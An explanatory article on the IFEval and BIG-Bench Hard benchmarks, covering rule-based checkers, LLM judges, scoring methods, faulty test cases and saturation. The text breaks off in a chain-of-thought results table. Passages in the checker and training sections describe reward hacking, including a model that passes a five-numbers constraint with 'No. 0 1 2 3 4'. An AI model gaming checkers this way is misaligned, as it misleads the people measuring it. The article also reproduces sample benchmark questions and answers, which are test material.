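# IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard: benchmarks that score language models with simple rules

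## How a program can grade a language model's answers

IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard are benchmarks, or standard tests, for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit. BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, consists of 23 tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and it comes with an answer key. Neither benchmark needs a human or a second model to mark the answers. Leading models now score close to the maximum on both. The best of the 66 models in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) scored 95.1% on IFEval, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the strongest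 models already scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard.

A benchmark measures an ability only indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for the phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to give a short answer to each problem. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the one in the key. Any such metric depends on judging each answer, and this is the hard part for free text because a model can word a good answer in many ways.

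### Human raters, LLM judges and fixed rules

People can grade anything they can read, including whether a poem is funny or an explanation is clear. But Zhou and colleagues objected that human evaluation is slow and expensive and depends on the particular annotators, so a second laboratory may get different scores. Many instructions are also vague, such as their example "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. People often disagree even about which of two answers is better. *Testing the Testers* (2025) cites 81% agreement between human raters in work on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations.

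An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers quickly and fairly cheaply. The 21 judges that Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had list prices between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Judges also looked accurate in early tests. In the MT-Bench work, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Agreement between raters is the right baseline, as *PromptOps* (2026) argues, because human labels vary too.

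Raw agreement flatters a judge, however. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading any of them, will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. The two careless graders get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. In the test by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench. It matched the human label on 84.9% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.511. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since the 84.9% figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie.

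Some of a judge's errors are also systematic. The best-known is position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, missed it by 19.2 points. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly stable from run to run, so repeating the test would not have exposed the bias. Judges' preference for longer answers, another old complaint, seems to have faded. Under the one rubric in the study, the correlation between length and verdict stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Zhou and colleagues avoided judges in 2023 for a more basic reason, which was that scores depend on the judge's accuracy, and nobody can guarantee that.

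The test's designers chose fixed rules instead. A checker is a program that decides whether an answer meets a condition or matches a key. It costs almost nothing per answer and gives the same result every time, and anyone can read the code to find out why an answer failed. The drawback is narrower scope, because a program can count words but can't recognise a funny tone. Most benchmark builders seem to accept this limit for at least part of their scoring. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match at least in part, compared with 17.1% for LLM judges and 13.0% for human ratings.

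### Checking a property and matching a key

Rules can do two rather different jobs. One is to check a property of the answer:

> Prompt: "Describe the city of Lisbon in under 100 words."  
> Check: count the words; pass if there are fewer than 100.

If a model is asked to describe Lisbon in under 100 words and the checker only counts words, a bad description of Lisbon can pass, and so can a description of Porto. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates the request, which is the task the user wants done (describe Lisbon), from the constraint, which is a condition the answer must meet (under 100 words). The checker tests only the constraint. In one of the paper's cases, a model had to answer a question and include exactly five numbers, and it passed with the reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFEval also checks only the constraints.

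The other job is to compare a final answer with a key:

Suppose a model is given the prompt "What is 17 + 26? Finish with 'The answer is:' and a number." The grading program reads what follows "The answer is:" and passes the response if the number is 43.

BIG-Bench Hard accepts only the correct answer to each question. Models usually do better on such questions when they write out intermediate steps first, a practice known as chain of thought. For the sum above, a model might write that 7 and 6 make 13, carry the 1, and only then give the total. The program then has to find the answer at the end of the response, which is easier if a set phrase comes just before it. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), which includes BIG-Bench Hard among its tests, uses a prompt that tells the model to think step by step and then put its answer after "The answer is:". Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*,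 a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Comparing a response with an answer key tests the final answer but not the reasoning, so a model that makes two mistakes and still reaches the correct answer, 43, gets full marks. A property check doesn't test whether the answer is correct, but it can be used for prompts that have no single right answer, such as a request for a poem or an email.

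### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a good answer that the checker rejects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may obey but put the sentence in bold, which many chat systems mark with asterisks, so a program looking for the exact string finds no match. Checking against an answer key can also produce false negatives. A program that compares "1/2" and "0.5" character by character will mark them as different, though they are equal. *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes that on a multiple-choice question, a model may write out the text of the correct option when the key holds only its letter.

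A false positive is a bad answer that the checker accepts. IFEval's looser scoring method, which is meant to reduce false negatives, can cause false positives. It also checks the answer with the first or last line removed, to ignore pleasantries such as "Sure, here it is:". An answer slightly over a word limit may then pass because removing a line shortens it.

Rules that check answers against a key err mostly by being too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Error rates also depend heavily on how the rules are set up. In another study in the survey, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten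 answers that were mathematically identical to the key. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation.

Rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that they recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions. *General-Reasoner* reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model used as a judge, had deemed correct. Gemini may have been too generous, so the true share of wrong rejections is probably smaller than that figure suggests. Still, in both cases the checkers rejected correct answers, so a low score can reflect unusual formatting as well as wrong answers.

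Some evaluators combine methods for this reason. *OpenCompass* (2026) describes an evaluation platform from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one of its modes, rules grade every answer, and an LLM judge then checks only the ones they reject. This makes sense if a rule's "pass" is more trustworthy than its "fail". However, the judge would not check the five-numbers reply above, because the rule passed it.

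Whether that reply is a false positive depends on what the test is for. Gupta and Joshi define checker errors against the verdict that the designer intended. The checker was right if the designer wanted to test whether the model can produce exactly five numbers, but wrong if the designer wanted to test whether the model follows instructions usefully. In the second case, debugging won't help, because the program did exactly what its code specified.

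### What a score can and cannot tell

The chance baseline is the score that random guessing would earn. It is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 55% is barely better than guessing. This matters for BIG-Bench Hard because, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, 8 of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers. *ReSyn* (2026) uses both the chance baseline and the score from always giving the most common answer in the key.

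Property checks have no such simple baseline, but models can pass them by accident too. One sample prompt in Zhou and colleagues' paper is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The sample response is a single line with a name, a place and a year. Even without the limit in the prompt, a model would very likely have stayed within it.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give MATH-500 as an example. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so only five questions out of 500 separated first place from fifth, well within the noise by their estimate. Using an index based on public leaderboards, they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard was not among the 29, although Kazemi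 and colleagues and *SUPERNOVA* both describe it as saturated. The discrepancy probably arises because many of the leaderboards omit newer models, a limitation Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. They also stress that saturation is not bad in itself, since on a sound test it may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

A model can also score high because its training data contained test items, a problem called contamination. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are available. Akhtar and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with high accuracy, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before.

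Overfitting to a benchmark is a broader problem, in which a model improves on the benchmark's own kinds of items but not on similar new ones. A model trained heavily on word limits and comma bans might obey those and still fail a formatting rule it wasn't trained on. This can happen even if no test items leak. As Bean and colleagues explain, developers who work to improve scores on a popular benchmark will tend to keep the techniques that suit it, even if they act in good faith. Outsiders can find it hard to tell overfitting of this kind from contamination by leaked test items. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination, but overfitting without any leak would also produce a drop.

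Developers also use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. For the sum above, only answers that end in 43 earn the reward. The method is inexpensive for the same reasons as rule-based grading, and it has the same errors. It can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted.

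Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Even a checker that makes no errors can leave this kind of gap, since a perfect word counter shows only that a model can keep to a word count. Concluding that the model follows instructions well, or that it reasons well because it solved 23 puzzle-like tasks, requires further evidence. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review offered any evidence of construct validity.

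## IFEval: 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check

IFEval consists of 541 prompts. Each one combines a request for something like a blog post or a cover letter with one to three constraints on the form of the answer. Zhou and colleagues at Google released the prompts and the programs that check the answers in November 2023. They accepted that a program can check very few instructions perfectly, because almost every rule has edge cases.

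### The constraints and their settings

The 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "sneaker" at least 10 times |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Kannada |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.P.S" |
| Detectable format | 6 | Include exactly three bullet points |
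| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word before answering it |
| Change of case | 3 | Write in capital letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | Put the whole answer in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose types of instruction that they thought were either easy to check or common in practice. People ask for word limits, or for output in JSON, a data format that other software can read. Few would ask for a minimum number of appearances of the letter n, but a program can count them. One prompt in the set requires at least four sentences on a feature of Android phones, with the letter n appearing at least three times. An answer of that length would almost certainly meet the letter requirement anyway.

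Most instruction types have settings. The word-count type takes a relation ("at least", "around" or "at most") and a number. In one test case, the model must write a blog post about sleeping well, and the data file stores the prompt's text separately from the settings "at least" and 400. The model receives only the text and the checker uses only the settings, so a test case works properly only if the two match.

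Some combinations of instructions take planning. One prompt calls for a blog post with a title, fewer than five sentences and at least 250 words, so the sentences must average more than 60 words. Another calls for at least 60 sentences in fewer than 600 words, which leaves an average of fewer than ten words per sentence.

Many prompts also contain conditions that no checker tests. One prompt is for a song with at least ten capitalised words that are adjectives or verbs. The checker for capitalised words has settings for a number and a relation, such as "at least", but not for the part of speech, so ten capitalised nouns would pass.

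### How Google made the prompts

The easiest method would have been to take a request such as "write an essay" and attach constraints at random. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. Some constraints would conflict, such as five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. The wording would also be repetitive, and it would then be hard to tell whether a model could follow an instruction or only one phrasing of it. They therefore worked in four steps:

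1. They generated a set of base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which means showing a language model a few worked examples before the new case, to find illogical prompts. They removed these.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one by one.

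The third step, rephrasing, varied the wording of the prompts. The rule against capital letters appears in one prompt as "no capital letters are allowed" and in another as a demand that not a single letter be capitalised "whatsoever". But if the new wording changes the meaning of a constraint and nobody updates the settings, the checker will test for something the prompt no longer requires, an error that only the final check by hand could catch.

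The 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Most of the prompts ask for short pieces of writing, such as poems, riddles, travel plans and job applications. Some are odd, such as one that asks for the difference between "the Apple and Albania" in an email with at least six placeholders. Zhou and colleagues listed closer ties to real-world use among their planned improvements.

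### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring tests each constraint on the answer exactly as the model wrote it:

is_followed(resp, inst) = True if the response meets the constraint, and False otherwise

Here resp is the response and inst is a single constraint. Google Research's scoring code adds a rule that an empty response fails every constraint. Without this rule, a model could satisfy "use no commas" by writing nothing.

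Loose scoring is an attempt to forgive harmless extras. It uses three edits. The first removes the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the second deletes the first line of the response, and the third deletes the last line. Each edit can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. The response meets the constraint if any version does:

loose(resp, inst) = True if is_followed(v, inst) is True for at least one version v, and False otherwise

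Because the original is one of the eight, a loose score cannot be lower than the strict score for the same answers. A comment in Google Research's code describes the loose check as "an upper bound".

Suppose a prompt requires a description of a town with three constraints: at least 50 words, no commas, and the closing phrase "Hope you agree with me." The model's answer has 52 words. It opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", continues with 43 words that contain no commas, and puts the closing phrase on a line of its own. There are no asterisks to remove, so only four of the eight versions differ:

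| Version of the answer | Words | At least 50 words | No commas | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 52 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| First line removed | 48 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Last line removed | 47 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both lines removed | 43 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Strict scoring uses only the top row. The answer passes two of the three constraints, but the comma after "Sure" breaks the other one, so the prompt as a whole fails.

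Under loose scoring, the answer passes all three constraints, even though no row of the table has three passes. The code checks each constraint separately against every version of the answer. The word count and the closing phrase pass on the answer as written, and the comma rule passes once the first line is removed.

It is hard to argue that this answer does what the user wanted, because the text contains a comma with the opening line and is too short without it. A fairer rule might require a single version to meet every constraint, and this answer would then fail.

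Loose scoring can produce false positives even on a single constraint, so Zhou and colleagues offered it as a complement to strict scoring.

### Four scores from one set of answers

A developer can count passes by prompt or by constraint:

Prompt-level accuracy = prompts with every constraint met / 541

Instruction-level accuracy = constraints met / 834

Each of these has a strict and a loose form, which makes four scores. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports strict results for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. The version trained in the ordinary way passed 380 prompts (70.24%) and met 647 constraints (77.58%). It failed 161 prompts but only 187 constraints, so it missed just one constraint on at least 135 of the failed prompts.

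Prompt-level accuracy is the more demanding measure for prompts with several constraints. If a model met each constraint independently 90% of the time, it would pass 90% of the prompts with one constraint but only 0.9³, or about 73%, of those with three. This is why prompt-level accuracy is usually lower than instruction-level accuracy, but it can be higher. If a model passed a prompt with one constraint and failed all three constraints of another, its prompt-level accuracy would be 50% and its instruction-level accuracy would be 25%.

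In the worked example above, the answer receives no credit on the prompt-level strict score and credit for two of three constraints on the instruction-level strict score. It receives full credit on both loose scores.

Some evaluators combine the four. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the documentation for a UK government implementation of the test, defines a final accuracy that is simply their average. Working out the uncertainty of this average takes some care, because constraints that share an answer are not independent. A model that misunderstands a prompt, for example, may miss all of its constraints at once. Inspect Evals therefore gives each constraint an adjusted score:

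½ × (s_{p,i} + (n̄ / n_p) × s_p)

Here s_{p,i} is the result for constraint i of prompt p, averaged over strict and loose scoring, and s_p is the same average for the whole prompt. Prompt p has n_p constraints, and n̄ is the mean number per prompt. The factor n̄ / n_p stops a prompt with three constraints from counting three times in the prompt-level half of the average. The mean of these adjusted scores equals the final accuracy, and the software computes its standard error by treating each prompt's constraints as one cluster.

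Google's code also prints the accuracy for each group and each type, so a developer can see whether a model has trouble with, say, letter counts but not with bullet points.

### The first results

Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's model at the time:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
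| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |
| Average of the four | 81.28% | 51.22% |

The researchers collected PaLM 2 S's answers in August and GPT-4's in November, and they cautioned that the models differ too much in size for a direct comparison. Under the strictest score, GPT-4 passed 416 prompts and PaLM 2 S passed 233, which left plenty of room to measure improvement in later models.

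Loose scoring made a modest difference, adding 13 passed prompts for GPT-4 and 21 for PaLM 2 S. Even if all of GPT-4's extra passes came from mixing versions, as in the town example, mixing would have raised its prompt-level score by only 2.4 percentage points.

The choice between prompts and constraints matters more. GPT-4's highest and lowest of the four scores differ by 8.5 points, although all four are calculated from the same answers. An "IFEval score" with no further description could therefore mean quite different things, and developers do not all quote the same one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used prompt-level strict accuracy, following the reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.

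### Faulty test cases

Dong and colleagues built a harder benchmark, IFEval++, from IFEval. It tests each case with ten slightly different prompts. They first corrected the original, because their own review and reports from other users had revealed four classes of fault, which they describe in an appendix.

Some faults were in the checkers. One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Dong and colleagues changed the code to accept any character.

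In other cases the text contradicted the settings. One prompt required the letter o at least six times, but the checker was set to "less than" six. It would therefore fail a response that followed the prompt and might pass one that ignored it. Here Dong and colleagues instead rewrote the text to match the setting.

There were also typing errors. A prompt for two travel tables said to separate them with exactly six asterisks, and then displayed seven.

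The last class consists of prompts that no answer can satisfy. One told the model to repeat the request word for word without using commas, but the request contained commas. The second step of Google's procedure should have filtered out such conflicts, but both it and the manual check missed them.

The appendix describes the number of faulty cases only as small. However, the case numbers in its list of rewritten prompts add up to 49, or 9.1% of the test. They are not equally serious:

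| Problem in the original prompt | Cases |
|---|---|
| Required all capitals or all lower case but did not specify English, which the checker expects | 29 |
| Required two responses but did not say that they must differ | 4 |
| Required "at least" a number of sections where the checker expects exactly that number | 1 |
| Allowed only one language, which could conflict with required English words | 3 |
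| Contradicted the checker's settings | 5 |
| Contained a typing error | 1 |
| Combined incompatible constraints | 6 |

The 29 cases in the top row probably did little harm, because most models answer an English prompt in English anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' list of types, the standard wording for the capital-letters constraint includes "in English", which the rephrasing step probably dropped while the checker stayed the same. A similar slip could explain how "exactly" became "at least".

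The 11 contradictory and incompatible cases are more serious. A perfectly obedient model would probably fail all 11 under prompt-level strict scoring on the original test, so it would score 530 out of 541, or 98.0%. To score higher, a model would have to break some of the instructions in the text.

Loose scoring can hide the problem. Suppose a model repeats the request, commas included, on the first line and then writes a story without commas. The full answer passes the repetition check, and the version without its first line passes the comma check. The model therefore gets full marks on a prompt that Dong and colleagues class as unachievable, for the same reason that the town description passed.

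This matters little when the gap between two models is large. GPT-4 passed 183 more prompts than PaLM 2 S in 2023, and a few dozen faulty cases could not have reversed that result. It matters more near the maximum score, where models can differ by only a few prompts, each worth 0.18 percentage points. On the corrected test, Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 and 95.6% for the next-best model, a difference of two prompts. On the original test, one model could gain that much over another just by ignoring two contradictory instructions.

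Correcting the faults still leaves sampling error. For a score of 95.9% on 541 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.959 × 0.041 / 541), or about 0.9 points. A lead of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that one model follows instructions better than another.

### Scores in 2026

Leading models took about two years to get close to the top. Dong and colleagues measured 61.6% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, the month in which IFEval appeared, against GPT-5's 95.9% in 2025. By 2026, some models small enough to run on a phone or a laptop also had high scores:

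| Model | Parameters | IFEval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 98.9% | Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 97.2% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion (effective) | 96.7% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion (effective) | 94.6% | Google DeepMind |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 1.2 billion | 86.23% | Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* |
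| Granite-4.0-h-1b | about 1 billion | 80.08% | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 73.68% | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 63.25% | Liquid AI |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 52.37% | Liquid AI |

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, reports the average of the four scores. GPT-4 averaged 81.28% in 2023, and a Liquid AI model with 1.2 billion parameters now does better. The company measured the model running on a Samsung phone in 719 megabytes of memory. Models with around one billion parameters range from 52% to 86%, so size alone doesn't explain such results. Liquid AI attributes its model's performance to more training data and more reinforcement learning.

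Google DeepMind labels its figures only "IFEval", and they are probably not prompt-level strict scores on the original test. At the prompt level, Gemma 4 31B's 98.9% would mean 535 passes and six failures. The audit lists six prompts with incompatible constraints, which every response should fail under strict checking, so the model would have had to pass all the others, including the five whose text contradicts the settings. It seems more likely that the score is loose or instruction-level, or that the prompts were corrected.

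The method also seems to have differed for an older model, Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind gives it 90.4%, while Dong and colleagues measured 84.3%. The choice of score could account for the whole 6.1-point gap, since GPT-4's highest and lowest scores in 2023 were 8.5 points apart, but other differences in the set-up may have contributed.

When a model reasons before answering, it is also unclear which text the checkers should cover. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes an evaluation set-up in which they run on the model's entire output, including the reasoning. A response can then fail a no-comma constraint because of a comma in the reasoning, even if the final answer has none. The paper instead scores only the final answers of two models, at 77.6% and 78.2%, and warns against comparing these figures with a published score from the other set-up.

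IFEval still separates weak models from strong ones, but over a narrow range. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, the lowest of the 66 models scored 56.7%, about 38 points below the best. On the other three benchmarks, which test science, general knowledge and mathematics, the spread is at least 63 points. Grok-3 Mini leads on IFEval but on none of the others, where Gemini 3 Pro leads on two and GPT-5 Mini on the third. With scores this close, first place on IFEval may be partly due to luck.

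Despite near-perfect scores on IFEval, models still often fail other constraints that a program can check. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three such constraints. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4% of the conversations. Conversation length does not seem to be the cause, since Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect between four and ten turns. Models often failed even with only one constraint. Much of the difference is probably due to the constraints themselves, which came from IFBench, a later test with 58 types that IFEval lacks.

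## BIG-Bench Hard: 23 reasoning tasks with an answer key

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The collection covers biology, physics, logic puzzles, common sense and social bias. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues chose the 23 tasks in 2022 because no language model had yet beaten the average human rater on them.

### From 204 tasks to 23

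Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, give the fullest list of the selection rules. Suzgun and colleagues dropped a task if any of these applied:

- It had more than three subtasks.
- It had fewer than 103 examples.
- It had no scores from human raters.
- Its metric was neither multiple choice nor exact match.
- The best reported model beat the average human rater.

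The last rule made the benchmark hard, but only relative to the models and raters of the time. Raters did badly on some tasks. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lists an average human score of 10% on multi-step arithmetic, where the best rater got 25%, and an average of 40% on logical deduction. Over all 23 tasks, the average rater scored 68% and the best rater 95%.

Suzgun and colleagues then drew a random sample of up to 250 questions from each task or subtask, for a total of 6,511, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The total is more than 23 × 250 because two tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in three sizes each. Some versions of the dataset treat each size as a separate task and therefore list 27, as *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) explains.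 *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 27 tasks and the same 6,511 questions. Three of the 27 sets have fewer than 250 questions: causal judgement has 187, sarcasm detection 178 and the penguin table 146.

Whether the benchmark is counted as 23 tasks or 27 can change a score. The two tasks with three sizes contain 1,500 of the 6,511 questions, so they make up 23% of an average over questions but only 9% of an average over the 23 tasks. Some evaluators use fewer questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used 5,511, which is the number left if each of these two tasks keeps only one size.

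### What the tasks ask

Researchers usually divide the tasks into two groups. Language tasks depend on knowledge of words, people or the world, while a short program could solve most of the algorithmic ones. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, list 12 tasks in the first group and 11 in the second:

| Language task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Causal judgement | Predict how a typical person would judge cause or intention in a story |
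| Date understanding | Work out a date from clues |
| Disambiguation QA | Decide whom a pronoun refers to, or that it is unclear |
| Formal fallacies | Decide whether an argument is logically valid |
| Hyperbaton | Pick the phrase with its adjectives in the usual English order |
| Movie recommendation | Pick a film similar to those in a list |
| Penguins in a table | Answer questions about a small table |
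| Reasoning about coloured objects | Answer questions about the colours of things on a surface |
| Ruin names | Pick the funny misspelling of a band or film name |
| Salient translation error detection | Name the type of mistake in a translation from German |
| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic sentence of two |
| Sports understanding | Decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible |

| Algorithmic task | What the model must do |
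|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Evaluate a formula built from True, False, "and", "or" and "not" |
| Dyck languages | Close a series of open brackets correctly |
| Geometric shapes | Name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces |
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of several objects from clues |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Calculate a nested sum |
| Navigate | Decide whether a walk ends where it began |
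| Object counting | Count the items of one kind in a list |
| Temporal sequences | Find when a person was free during a day |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow a series of swaps |
| Web of lies | Decide whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth |
| Word sorting | Put words in alphabetical order |

Kearns gives a sample question for most of the tasks. In one from tracking shuffled objects, three players each hold a ball. Alice starts with yellow, Bob with blue and Claire with pink. After three swaps, the model must say which ball Bob has:

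| Event | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |
| Claire and Bob swap | blue | yellow | pink |

Bob ends with the yellow ball, which is option A. Each row depends on the one before, so a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. A person would find the problem easy with a pencil but tedious to work out mentally.

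The sample question for date understanding asks for the date ten days before Christmas Eve 1937. The question doesn't state that Christmas Eve is 24 December, so the model must supply that fact before subtracting ten days to get the correct answer, option D (12/14/1937).

Other language tasks are harder to divide into steps. One sarcasm question offers two nearly identical sentences about having interests and researching them. One ends by calling this "a huge waste" and the other "a huge deal", and the answer key marks the "huge waste" sentence as sarcastic. A reader can explain that choice afterwards, but no obvious series of steps leads to it.

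### Two ways to score an answer

Evaluators score BBH either by extracting an answer from text that the model writes or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the options.

To help extract the answer, the usual prompt starts with three solved examples from the same task. Each includes a chain of thought and ends with a sentence such as "So the answer is False." The model tends to copy this pattern. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, gave an answer on almost all tasks when Schaeffer and colleagues ran the benchmark on it.

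Extraction works less well when a model's output doesn't follow the pattern. A program that looks for a single capital letter might take the "A" from "A kite has four sides" as the answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that, on the harder successor to BBH, extraction failed for 42.9% of outputs from Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

Option scoring avoids this problem. The program shows the model a question with lettered options and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. Kearns used BBH results scored this way from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 open models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes that option scoring leaves no written answer for the program to misread and gives the same result on every run.

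But a model scored this way usually has to choose without writing any intermediate steps. Suppose that, on the question about the three balls, it gives A a probability of 30%, B 45% and C 25%. Option scoring records B, which is wrong. The same model might work through the swaps correctly if it could write them down, and answer extraction would then record A.

Option scoring also requires a set of possible answers for each question. The leaderboard gives object counting 19 options, although the original question asks only for a number. Kearns left out four tasks that lack results for some of the models: Dyck languages, multi-step arithmetic, translation errors and word sorting. A leaderboard score for BBH may therefore cover fewer tasks than a score from a developer's own report.

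The two methods can rank models differently. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared them on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with four chat models:

| Model | Most probable first token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma ranks last by probability but second by written answers. One reason for such gaps is that a chat model may begin its response with "Sure" or a refusal instead of a letter, so the letter probabilities describe a response it would not give. In the worst case reported in *My Answer is C* (2024), the most probable option differed from the written answer more than 60% of the time.

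The problem may be smaller for models in general. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary comparison of 51 models, found that ordinary option scoring and short written answers improved with model size in much the same way. A third method turns each option into a statement and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Its accuracy over ten datasets, including BBH, rose only slowly with size, and training models to follow instructions made little difference. A score described only as "based on probabilities" could therefore come from either option scoring or statement ranking, which scale differently.

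Ordinary option scoring and short written answers both leave a model no room to reason, and on BBH this may matter more than which of the two is used. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version of Google's PaLM 2-S trained on code scored 49% when it answered directly, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 47%. When both models wrote a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 73% to 61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt included an extra instruction to follow the examples strictly, so the comparison is not quite even, but a 12-point gap is large.

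### What chain of thought changed

Li and colleagues report results for every task with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT's later versions. A selection shows how uneven the effect was:

| Task | Average human | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 86% | 30% | 82% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 10% | 0% | 48% |
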